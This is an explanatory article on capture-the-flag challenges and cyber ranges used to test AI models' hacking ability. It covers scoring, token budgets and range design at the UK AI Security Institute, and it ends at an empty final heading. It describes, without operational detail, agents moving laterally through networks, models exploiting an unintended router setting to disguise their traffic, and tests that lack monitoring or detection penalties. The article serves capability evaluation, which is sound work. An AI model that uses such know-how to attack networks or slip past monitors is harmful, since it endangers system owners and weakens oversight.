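# Capture-the-flag challenges and realistic cyber ranges as tests of AI hacking ability

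## What the two kinds of test are and what they score

Large language models can write code and run commands, and since 2023 AI companies, universities and government institutes have been testing how well they can break into computer systems. Companies use the results to help decide how to release a model, and governments use them to advise organisations on defence. Most published results come from two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a puzzle, usually on one machine, in which the author plants a weakness and whoever exploits it finds a hidden string of text called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where an attack can run from start to finish without harming anyone. The same model can do well in one format and badly in the other, so a percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers built and what they counted.

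### A CTF challenge from setup to grading

CTF began as a contest between human teams. Universities, security companies and governments still host competitions every year. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of contest. In jeopardy contests, teams solve separate puzzles in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In attack-and-defence contests, each team guards its own services while attacking everyone else's. The collections that testers most often run AI models on are jeopardy-style.

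*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge that has all the usual parts. The target is a small website that asks for a password and a one-time code. The challenge's author left two weaknesses in it: a file contains the login details, and a programming error lets a visitor skip the code check. The agent being tested is a language model together with its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and memory. It receives a one-line goal, the site's address and a copy of the site's files with a dummy flag in place of the real one. It works from a Linux container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a small separate computer. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the memory. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. A short program then scores the answer 1 if it matches the flag and 0 if it doesn't.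 The Cybench team also wrote a working solution for every challenge and reruns these solutions automatically to check that the challenges still work, which is possible only because each challenge has a known way in.

Automatic grading made the format attractive to AI researchers early on. *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 tasks from the practice site picoCTF into an interactive test, and GPT-4 solved 40 of them, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026). *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) places picoCTF at high-school level. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) followed with university-level tasks, and two months later Cybench added 40 professional-level ones from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The competitions also supplied a human baseline, the fastest team's time on each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When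 Cybench was published, the best models working unaided solved only tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, also adapted public challenges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, Ghanem (2025) mentions their easy grading and ready-made human baseline. By 2025, AI companies had widely adopted Cybench, according to Sanz-Gómez and colleagues.

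A correct flag is weak evidence of hacking skill unless the model attacked the challenge to get it. Milner and colleagues had two language models review the command logs of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges and judge whether each log showed an actual attack before the flag appeared. Depending on the collection of challenges, it did for 62 to 87% of the recovered flags. In other cases, the flag was readable without an attack, or the model had remembered or looked up a published solution. Some flags without a visible attack were still solved legitimately. When people checked the 127 flags that had appeared only in a model's reasoning, they found that the model had worked out 115 of them there and recalled 9 from training. Counting only the attacks visible in the logs lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6% and changed the ranking. Published solutions are a particular problem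 for reused challenges. Milner and colleagues cite a 2026 project, CTFusion, in which agents scored 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% on challenges from live competitions.

### A cyber range

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the institute's ranges as expert-built networks of hosts (physical or virtual machines), services and vulnerabilities that form a chain of attack. Firewalls divide the hosts into segments, so a receptionist's PC, for example, can reach the mail server but not the payroll database. The ranges also have accounts for invented employees and unattended programs, and each account has its own permissions.

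In a cyber range, the agent usually starts with a foothold, a first machine or account inside the network, as if someone had already been tricked into giving it access. It then has to move from one host or account to the next (lateral movement) until it reaches a final goal, such as control of the whole network. AISI's range The Last Ones, for example, has about 20 hosts in four segments and a chain of 32 steps.

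Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges differ mostly in what surrounds the weakness to be exploited, and both can be scored by flags. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a range in which progress means finding nine flags in sequence. Ghanem argues that a range should also check for effects, such as whether stolen data left the network or whether an emulated industrial controller changed its behaviour.

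### What changes between the formats

Seven features usually change together when testers move from CTF challenges to ranges, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the score. The entries on hosts, operating systems and defences largely follow Ghanem.

| Feature | Usual CTF challenge | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | One, or a few containers that can all reach each other | Many, in separate segments |
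| Routes to the goal | One, which the author planned | A planned chain, sometimes with side routes that nobody planned |
| Irrelevant services and data | Few | From almost none to most of the network |
| Kind of weakness | Mostly software bugs | Bugs and misconfigurations |
| Version drift | Little or none | Possible |
| Operating systems | Linux | Linux and Windows, occasionally industrial equipment |
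| Defences | None | Often none, sometimes automated protection or monitoring |

A software bug is an error in a program's code, and an update can remove it. A misconfiguration is a setting or habit that weakens security even though every program works as its makers intended, such as a reused password or an account with more permissions than its owner needs. A misconfiguration is often unique to one organisation, so an agent cannot look it up in a catalogue of known flaws. AISI reports a real one that let an ordinary user reach other people's workloads and data. The attack chained five independent steps, and a model found it for under £150 in usage fees. AISI's engineers could follow the attack path but called it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

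Version drift occurs when a host runs a different software version from the one its documentation or a known exploit assumes. The Cybench example has none, because the agent reads a copy of the files that run on the server. In a company network, the agent has to find out what is running, and a technique it learned in training may fail without a helpful error message.

The word "realistic" tends to conflate three properties that can vary separately. Size is the number of hosts and accounts. Noise is everything in the environment that does not help to reach the goal, including dead ends and harmless data. Hardening is the set of controls that close routes or make them harder to use. For example, one server with forty services, only one of which matters, is a small but noisy environment. A network of two thousand unpatched office PCs on one segment is large but poorly hardened.

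AISI's Zero Energy range is hardened but small, with no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a working company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, which the institute calls small and weakly defended, and its designers planted no route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks suspicious behaviour). Despite this hardening, the range had no active defender, meaning a person or AI program that watches the network and responds to the attack.

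### One reused password in two settings

Suppose a system administrator has used the same password for two accounts. What follows is invented, but nothing in it is unusual.

A CTF challenge built on a reused password can fit on one machine. The agent learns from the task text that the flag is behind the administrator's login on a website, and it gets a folder of four files. One is an old settings file that contains the password for another account. The agent tries that password on the administrator's login, it works, and the flag is on the next page.

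The same password could also be placed in an office network of twelve hosts: six staff PCs, a mail server, a file server, an internal wiki, a forgotten test server, a backup server and a payroll database. The backup server and the payroll database are in a segment that the staff PCs cannot reach. The agent starts on one of the PCs with a sales assistant's account, and its goal is to read a particular payroll record. The settings file containing the password is on the file server among nine thousand other documents. The password opens the test server, which holds nothing worth stealing but was left connected to both segments. The administrator reused the password for the nightly backup account, which can read the payroll database.

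The weakness is no harder to exploit than before, since the decisive act is still to enter a known password. But the puzzle had spared the agent nearly all of this:

- It has to find out which hosts exist and which of them it can reach from where it is.
- It has to search nine thousand documents without anyone having told it that a password is what it needs, and to sort live passwords from dead ones.
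- It has to suspect that the administrator reused the password, and then work out where. Thirty accounts on twelve hosts would make up to 360 combinations to try, and an account may lock after a few wrong guesses.
- It has to see that the dull test server matters because of its connections.
- Over hours of work it must keep track of what it has tried, and abandon a dead end before the budget is gone.
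- It must recognise success, because a payroll record does not look like a flag.

The same clutter may also contain a second way to break in that the designers never noticed. This is much less likely in a folder of four files.

### The scores

A model's output varies from run to run, so testers repeat each task. AISI typically runs five or ten attempts per task. A task's success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and testers average these rates to score a whole collection of tasks.

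Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of about 97%. Testers who have made *n* attempts and seen *c* successes can estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures. They have to do this task by task. A model that always solves one task and never solves another has an average success rate of 50%, and its average pass@10 is also 50%, because ten more tries at the impossible task add nothing.

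Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and pass@1 for one whose first mistake sets off an alarm. Reports often mix the two styles. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber skills, reports 20 of 22 challenges solved "at least once" in one suite and an average success rate of 59% in another. More attempts would raise the first kind of score but leave the second roughly unchanged, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence that one suite is easier.

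Ranges take so long, and agents finish them so rarely, that a plain success rate may be zero for every model. Testers therefore report both the number of full solves, which are attempts that reach the final goal, and the average number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model made 3 full solves of The Last Ones in 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The three full solves account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in total, so the other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps each, and the overall average of 22 may not match any single attempt.

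Step counts also don't account for differences in difficulty between steps, or show what an agent that stalls at step 11 could have done at step 20. AISI adds that a stall could mean either that the model lacked hacking skill or that it lost track of a long plan. One remedy is to test each stage separately, as AISI did for the first three of the nine flags in its earlier range. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit for correct answers to intermediate questions, such as which file contains the login details. In their sample run, the agent answered four of the five questions correctly and still found the flag.

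A human-time estimate is how long a person would need for a task, and testers produce it in quite different ways. Cybench uses the time of the fastest team in a competition, which is a demanding standard. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its CTF-style suite and used experts' guesses for the rest. It had few timings for the six longest tasks. AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is also an estimate. AISI uses such figures to compute a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes at 80% reliability. AISI calls these horizons inexact because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete some that take people a long time.

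### What the scaffold and the token budget do to every score

All of these scores depend on the setup in which the model was tested. AISI reports that a better scaffold (revised instructions, better tools and a different agent design) raised one leading model's success rate on a set of AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, and that the improved version needed only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate. Zhang and colleagues found that a richer terminal and web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o. In attack-and-defence contests, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that results differed by a factor of up to 2.6 depending on how well the model and scaffold suited each other.

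The token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, where a token is a word or part of one. AISI finds that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added 5 points (an invented figure), raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 100 million would add about 27. AISI also reports that agents solved around 8% of its CTF-style tasks only with 10 million tokens or more.

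A tight token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that, across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the time a human expert needs predicts how many tokens an agent will use. A range that would take an expert 20 hours therefore needs a far larger limit than a ten-minute puzzle, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, against 2.5 million on many of its CTF-style runs. The limit affects full solves more than any other measure, because the agent reaches the final steps when few tokens are left, while the average number of steps completed rises more gradually. Pass@k also requires a choice about how to divide the tokens, since 25 million can be used for ten short attempts or one long one, and the two may give very different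 results.

AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons so that it can compare new models with old ones. It says the cap understates what current models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often on even the longest tasks in the suite that AISI can no longer calculate a horizon for them.

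## Why realism can lower or raise a score: the arithmetic

A realistic test can be easier than a puzzle, because some features of a realistic network help the attacker. Longer attack chains and more clutter tend to lower a score, while extra ways in and easier weaknesses raise it. Calculations with invented numbers show how large each effect can be, and why the net effect can be a higher or lower score.

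### Long chains and second chances

Suppose a model succeeds at each step of an attack with probability $p$, regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its full-solve rate over $n$ steps is then $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, the model finishes a three-step puzzle 86% of the time and a 32-step range only 19% of the time, although its success rate per step is the same in both.

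If the model can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, its chance of passing a step rises to $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$. The full-solve rate on the range then rises from 19% to about 92%. Halving the error rate at each step without allowing retries would raise it only to 44%. With retries, a weaker model that passes each step 90% of the time on each try would finish the range 72% of the time. Over a long chain, noticing a failure and recovering from it can therefore matter more than skill at any single step.

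*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for long tasks in general, assuming that each step succeeds independently at the same rate and that the model never corrects itself. Under this formula, small gains in skill look much bigger on long tasks. If $p$ goes from 0.95 to 0.99, the score on the three-step puzzle rises from 86% to 97%, but the score on the 32-step range rises from 19% to 72%. A new model could thus look like a modest improvement on the puzzle and a breakthrough on the range.

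Real steps are not independent, so the true full-solve rate can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Suppose a model always passes 31 of the 32 steps and can never do the other one. Its average success per step is 97%, for which the formula gives a full-solve rate of 36%, but the true rate is zero. A second try would not change this, because retrying helps only when the first failure was partly bad luck. Now suppose half of a model's attempts go well, with 99% success at each step, and half go badly, with 91%. The average is 95%, but the full-solve rate is 39%, twice what the formula gives.

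Earlier mistakes can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering were mostly unaffected. The task did not involve hacking, but an agent several hours into a range also works from a long record of its own actions, including the failed ones.

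Cyber ranges themselves provide some evidence on chaining. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automatically assembled 1,148 ranges from known vulnerabilities, each with three hosts that the agent had to compromise in order. The best of four models, Kimi-K3, reached the first goal in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. If the later steps had been independent and as hard as the first, only 40% of runs would have reached the third goal. But after reaching the first goal, Kimi-K3 passed each later step about 87% of the time. One possible reason for this higher rate is that refusals counted as failures, and a model that refuses at the outset never reaches a second host. Still, a quarter of the Kimi-K3 runs that reached the first goal never reached the third, and for GPT-5.6-Luna it was nearly half.

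In the same project, real retries succeeded less often than the idealised second try would. While building the ranges, Jiang and colleagues gave an agent a working procedure for every host and had it carry out each attack from start to finish. Their system attributed 77 failures to the agent's execution. Giving the agent another 100 turns turned 14 of these failures into successes. When a separate agent first diagnosed what had gone wrong, retries succeeded in 31. Failed attacks tend to be harder than average, so a second try at one rarely succeeds as often as a first try at a fresh step.

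Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure is constant over a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on a set of mostly software tasks fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord took the fit as a sign that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes. The task results came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR. The paper also reported that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4 had, but still struggled where they had to seek out information for themselves.

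In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure fell as tasks went on, for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show this. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, most successes on long tasks will come from the easy ones, and the risk will appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models at a range of task lengths and found that steady decay of the $p^n$ kind fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy held up until a certain length and then dropped sharply. The formula is a reasonable first guess, but using it to predict a range score from results on short puzzles is risky.

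### The cost of searching through clutter

Suppose a network has 20 services, one of which is exploitable, and an agent needs 0.5 million tokens to examine each. It examines them in random order and recognises the exploitable one when it examines it. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it can examine five services, so it finds the exploitable one 25% of the time. With 10 million, it can examine all 20 and always finds it.

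If exploiting the service takes another 2 million tokens after finding it, an agent with 2.5 million succeeds only when it picks the right service first, which happens 5% of the time. In a puzzle with only that one service, the same budget is always enough. With 12 million tokens, the agent succeeds every time in both settings. The gap between the formats is therefore 95 percentage points at the smaller budget and zero at the larger, with the same model and the same weakness. This is one reason the larger budgets AISI has tested can change the comparison between formats as well as the scores.

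A good agent can also search using fewer tokens. If it could rule out a harmless service with 50,000 tokens instead of 500,000, it could check all 20 with 1 million. But an agent that wrongly dismisses the one exploitable service may never return to it, however large its budget.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of clutter by increasing the number of hosts visible to the agent from about 7 to about 50 while keeping each attack chain fixed. The full-solve rate fell by about ten percentage points for each of the four models, and the median number of tool calls rose by 51 to 74%. Every run had the same limit of one hour and 300 turns. GLM-5.2's median run grew from 34 minutes to a full hour, so a longer limit might have recovered some of its lost solves. But GPT-5.6-Luna's solve rate fell nearly as much even though its median run took only 35 minutes on the largest networks, so the time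 limit cannot fully explain the drop. The researchers also told the agents which services to attack, and solve rates might have fallen further if the agents had needed to find those services themselves.

How much harmless services on a host lower an agent's score depends partly on the agent's scaffold. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) placed one vulnerable service on a host with zero, one, three, five or seven harmless ones. Across four language models, an existing agent called VulnBot broke into 4% of hosts with up to three harmless services and 1.5% of those with five or seven. The paper's own agent, TermiAgent, showed no steady decline. With one model, Qwen3-30B, its success rate rose from 40% on hosts with no harmless services to 72% on hosts with seven. The hosts at most levels were a random sample, so the busier ones may have happened to have easier vulnerabilities.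 TermiAgent also retrieves only the memories that matter for its next action. Without this feature, it lost 79 of its 118 successes with Qwen3-30B, and the largest share of the losses was on the busiest hosts.

### Extra routes and accidental weaknesses

Suppose a model finds and completes the single route through a CTF challenge 50% of the time. A messier network might have three independent routes to the same goal, each of which the model finds and completes only 30% of the time. If the model has the budget to try all three, it reaches the goal with probability $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. The messier network is then the easier test, even though each of its routes is harder than the one through the CTF challenge.

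This works only if the routes differ in kind. If all three depend on a technique that the model doesn't know, it will fail on all of them, and the rate stays near 30%. Alternatives also help in the middle of a chain, where they act like retries. A chain of 12 steps with 80% success at each has a full-solve rate of 7%. With two independent ways past every step, each with an 80% chance of success, the rate is 61%.

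These extra routes can arise by accident. If each host independently has a 5% chance of an accidental weakness that leads to the goal, a network of 20 hosts has a 64% chance of containing at least one, compared with 5% for a one-host puzzle. Adding hosts therefore helps the attacker, who needs only one such weakness, whereas lengthening a chain makes success less likely because every step must work.

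Designers do make such mistakes. AISI's Zero Energy range had an unintended router setting, which Help Net Security reports let models disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first taking over an outward-facing host. In a statement quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI acknowledged that the models had started with more access than it intended, though without login credentials. Even when a range has a planned route, testers rarely know that it is the only one. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that each of their ranges has at least one working route, but say there could be others.

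### One rare skill or many common ones

The steps can also differ in difficulty. Suppose an expert-level puzzle requires a rare technique that a model manages 10% of the time, while a weakly defended network requires 12 routine steps, each of which it manages 95% of the time. The model solves the puzzle 10% of the time and completes the network 54% of the time, even though the network is longer and more realistic.

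The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Of AISI's two older ranges, The Last Ones has 32 steps, while Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only 7. AISI reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance, but of the two ranges, earlier models had solved only The Last Ones.

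### How two measures can rank models differently

Suppose two models each make ten attempts at a 32-step range. Model A completes 24 steps every time and then stalls. Model B finishes the range four times and stops after 8 steps in the other six attempts. Model A has the higher average, at 24 steps to Model B's 17.6, but Model B has a full-solve rate of 40% while Model A has no full solves.

Which measure is more useful depends on whether the model has help. Model A may be the greater concern if an attacker with some expertise could help it past the step where it stalls, but only Model B can finish the attack alone.

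In published results, full solves and average progress along the chain often rank models in the same order, as they did for all four models tested by Jiang and colleagues. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and never finished, which put it behind Mythos Preview on both measures. But most of the gap in average steps came from Mythos Preview's three full solves, since its other attempts averaged only about 18.

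Chance can also change a ranking. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 fully solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so a difference of one solve is not evidence that either model is better.

### Observations that would tell the effects apart

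To find out which of these effects causes a difference in scores between formats, testers would have to change one thing at a time and look for the pattern each effect would produce.

| Possible cause | What to change or record | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain | Test the steps separately, then in chains of several lengths | The model passes each step alone but finishes fewer of the longer chains |
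| Poor recovery | Add a harmless failed action to the record early in a run | Later steps go worse than in runs without it |
| Search cost | Raise the token budget, or remove harmless services | Either change closes most of the gap |
| Extra routes | Record the route of every successful run, then close the unplanned ones | Runs succeed by different routes, and the score falls as routes close |
| Rare skill | Test the hardest step alone with a generous budget | The model still fails nearly every time |

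Running each task more than once shows whether a model fails on the same tasks every time, which an average success rate does not show. Suppose a model succeeds in half of all its runs on a set of ranges. If it has a 50% chance of solving each range, two runs on the same range will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the ranges and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. The first pattern suggests that retries would help, and the second suggests that the model lacks a particular skill.

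Zhao uses this kind of comparison on METR's data and finds no evidence that the risk of failure declines within a task. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the risk appears to rise. That conclusion rests on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that simply continues. Zhao therefore proposes running the same task many times at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors. A cyber range already has natural stopping points for such a test because its designers know where each stage of the planned route ends.

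## What testers learned from building ranges

Some organisations that build cyber ranges have explained publicly why they moved beyond puzzles and what problems they ran into. These accounts help explain why some features are common in ranges and others rare. But each gives only one team's reasons and experience, so none can show how much a particular feature of a network raises or lowers a score. The most detailed account is the talk Ghanem gave in February 2025, when AISI was shifting most of its commissioning from CTF challenges to ranges.

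### What CTF challenges left out

AISI had favoured automated tests partly because it often has little time to test a new model before release. It commissioned its own CTF challenges before adapting any public ones because it thought its staff knew better than a contest organiser which risks they wanted to study. Ghanem still saw several shortcomings in the CTF format.

Many challenges run only on Linux servers, although corporate networks also contain Windows machines. A challenge's few containers can usually all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Convincing false leads are rare, and the agent has to do little reconnaissance, the slow work of finding out what is on a network. Ghanem calls much of this work "incredibly boring", which makes it a poor contest for human players, but it is probably one of the areas where testers most need to compare models with people.

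An agent usually succeeds just by finding a string, without having to cause the real-world effects that Ghanem wants tests to check for. Few challenges include good defensive monitoring, although Ghanem would probably want to check first whether an agent can avoid detection.

Ghanem concedes that testers could fix all of these problems within a CTF challenge. They could add a monitor or some decoy hosts, require further steps after the first break-in or, with more work, move the challenge to another operating system. The problems come mostly from the habit of basing new challenges on existing ones. If a model scores differently on puzzles and ranges, the reason may therefore be that the puzzles lacked decoys or Windows machines, which they could have included. AISI nevertheless built new environments from scratch, which made its tests more realistic but harder to compare with puzzles.

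Testers have been slow to add monitoring, even to ranges. In July 2026, 17 months after the talk, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) added AI agents that harden the network, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Against these defenders, the attacking agent succeeded in 0% to 55% of attempts, depending on the scenario.

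### Why AISI chose virtual machines

Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so they are small and start quickly, but a Linux computer can't run a Windows container directly. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and runs its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs many virtual machines on one physical server and connects them in whatever network the tester wants.

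AISI's testing software, Inspect, already worked with containers, including those managed by Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of them. For its ranges, AISI instead put a hypervisor on powerful physical servers and ran the hosts as virtual machines. This lets it mix operating systems, arrange the network as it likes and run unpatched software fairly safely. Ghanem says AISI decided against keeping Kubernetes and adding a tool that approximates firewalls between containers, because that setup would still have made it hard to host other operating systems and monitor the network realistically.

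In a flat network, an agent can see every possible target from its first machine. Firewalls between segments restrict what it can see, so it may have to take over a particular host before it can discover the next group of machines. It may then learn something there that makes an earlier dead end worth revisiting. Ghanem wanted ranges to test this backtracking, along with the ability to recognise that a weakness found in one part of the network might also exist in another.

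Virtual machines also help to contain the agent. AISI released tools for isolating agents in August 2025, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests and containers for simpler ones. In every version, Inspect, the program that runs the test, stays outside the isolated machines that the agent controls and sends in the commands that the model requests.

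The choice also made the range less realistic. Some Windows security features use their own hypervisor to keep login secrets away from the rest of the system. On a virtual machine, that means running one hypervisor inside another. This worked poorly in Zero Energy, so AISI switched the features off, according to Help Net Security. AISI's hardened range therefore lacked a defence that a well-protected company might have.

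### Why AISI couldn't use a ready-made range

Cyber ranges existed long before language models, and software can generate them automatically. Ghanem objects that generated ranges tend to lose the clues that link one host to another. In a real company, a PDF in one part of the network might describe how another part works. An intruder has to notice the document, remember it and see where the information applies. A generator that picks attack techniques from a stock and joins them together isn't designed to create such a document.

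In the earlier payroll example, the old settings file matters because one administrator used the same password in several places. A generator that filled each host separately might put a password file on one machine and a protected account on another, but the password wouldn't open the account. The generator could also add thousands of irrelevant documents without giving the agent anything to piece together.

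Later work has solved part of this problem. Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of combining known vulnerabilities into a network, with 200 proposed networks for each. When they chose vulnerabilities at random, 88.5% of the networks started up correctly, but their agent could complete the whole attack in only 4%. Such chains can break when one attack gives the intruder less than the next one requires. For example, a bug that only exposes files doesn't help if the next step requires running commands.

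Matching vulnerabilities by their published descriptions raised the share of working networks to 13.5%. The researchers then ran trial attacks to find out what each vulnerability actually gave an attacker, and matched that to what the next step needed, which raised the share to 43.5%. It rose to 60% when they also checked the practical requirements recorded in those trials, such as which connections an attack depends on.

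These checks make it likely that an attack can continue from one host to the next, but they don't produce a company whose documents and working habits point an intruder in the right direction. The ranges are also built from containers and link known software bugs in a single chain, so they don't show whether a generator could create a convincing office network with Windows accounts and misconfigurations. Another generator, ARCeR, builds ranges from written descriptions. According to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), it checks that the configuration is valid and that the range deploys, but not whether the scenario is realistic.

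Ranges for training people were a better starting point, but Ghanem found that they often restrict what the player can do. A lesson about one vulnerability works best if the student finds it, so the designer has little reason to add confusing alternatives. Attacking a company network is much more open-ended, and several weaknesses in a row may lead nowhere.

Other ranges dated from the early 2020s and suited the AI systems of that time, which learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* notes that older environments for training automated defenders tended to use either abstract simulation, which scales easily, or improvised test networks, which are more realistic. An abstract simulation might offer a scan as one item on a menu of moves. That suits a system learning which move to choose, but it doesn't test whether a language model can type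 a working command, read the output and correct a mistake.

Ghanem also suggests that better ranges were scarce because the people who know how to build a realistic company network are mostly busy defending real ones. Ghanem thinks this is probably a good thing. Good test copies of working systems are hard to find even inside companies, because keeping a copy up to date takes effort that could go into securing the original.

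AISI has dealt with the shortage partly by hiring outside experts. The US security company SpecterOps helped it build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture, Help Net Security reports. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, a sales page, describes dozens of ready-made scenarios drawn from attacks its staff have carried out in clients' networks. Their origin is good evidence that the individual steps are realistic. But a collection of attacks that worked can't show how common such routes are among companies, so a model's success rate on these scenarios would not be its success rate against companies in general.

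More ranges are now for sale than when Ghanem spoke. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that Hack The Box, a company known for security training, has opened a range for AI agents with thousands of regularly updated targets. The company says the range reflects the complexity of real businesses. The number of targets is weak evidence of that, since each one could be a standalone puzzle.

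### What a range costs to build and run

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. Once the strongest models solve a range every time, testers can no longer use it to compare them and have to build a harder one. Generating ranges automatically is far quicker. Jiang and colleagues needed an average of 16.2 minutes to set up each proposed network and try the attack once, but they started with vulnerable programs that others had already packaged, and each network had only three hosts to compromise.

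Every attempt changes the range. An agent may create accounts, alter settings or leave files behind, so the next agent could find part of the work already done. RAND's researchers saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had achieved against the same target. A real attacker might welcome this, but in a test it would give the second model credit for the first one's work. A tester can reset a small puzzle by deleting its container and starting a new one, but resetting a range requires restoring every host to the same starting state, including its accounts and scheduled programs. Running several attempts at once requires a separate copy of the network for each.

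Long attempts limit how often testers can repeat them. On Zero Energy, the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, Help Net Security reports. Twelve runs of 42.6 hours, one after another, would take about three weeks. Running them at the same time on twelve copies of the range would take about two days but need twelve times the hardware. Long runs are therefore a problem for an institute that may have only a short time with a model before its release. Technical faults also matter more when there are few runs. AISI lost one of its GPT-6 Astra runs to an infrastructure problem, according to Mathur.

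Few repetitions leave a wide margin of error. A model that succeeds in all twelve attempts could still have a true success rate as low as about 74%. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise or stable enough. This can make better use of a fixed budget, but it can't make up for having only a few ranges. With a hundred attempts at one range, testers would get a precise success rate for that network but would still learn little about how the model would do on another. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks because they come from fewer scenarios.

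Grading is also harder. To check for a real-world effect, a tester has to build something that can record it. Testers can measure partial progress by counting the planned steps, or checkpoints, that an agent completes. They can also have another AI model read the logs and summarise where agents get stuck. Ghanem finds these summaries useful when there are hundreds or thousands of runs.

Checkpoints understate an agent's progress if it takes a path the designers didn't expect, such as reaching the payroll database without touching the test server. Testers can allow for several paths, as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* does with attack trees, but they can't list a path nobody has thought of. A log reader can recognise an unfamiliar path, but it may misjudge what the agent achieved.

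Ghanem also expected the logs to show defenders what an AI attack looks like on a network, so that they could learn to detect one. AISI's experts also give a model hints during a hard task to see how close it was to solving the task alone. The result is only qualitative, but it may show that a model that scored zero needed just one hint.

### Unexpected routes and broken rules

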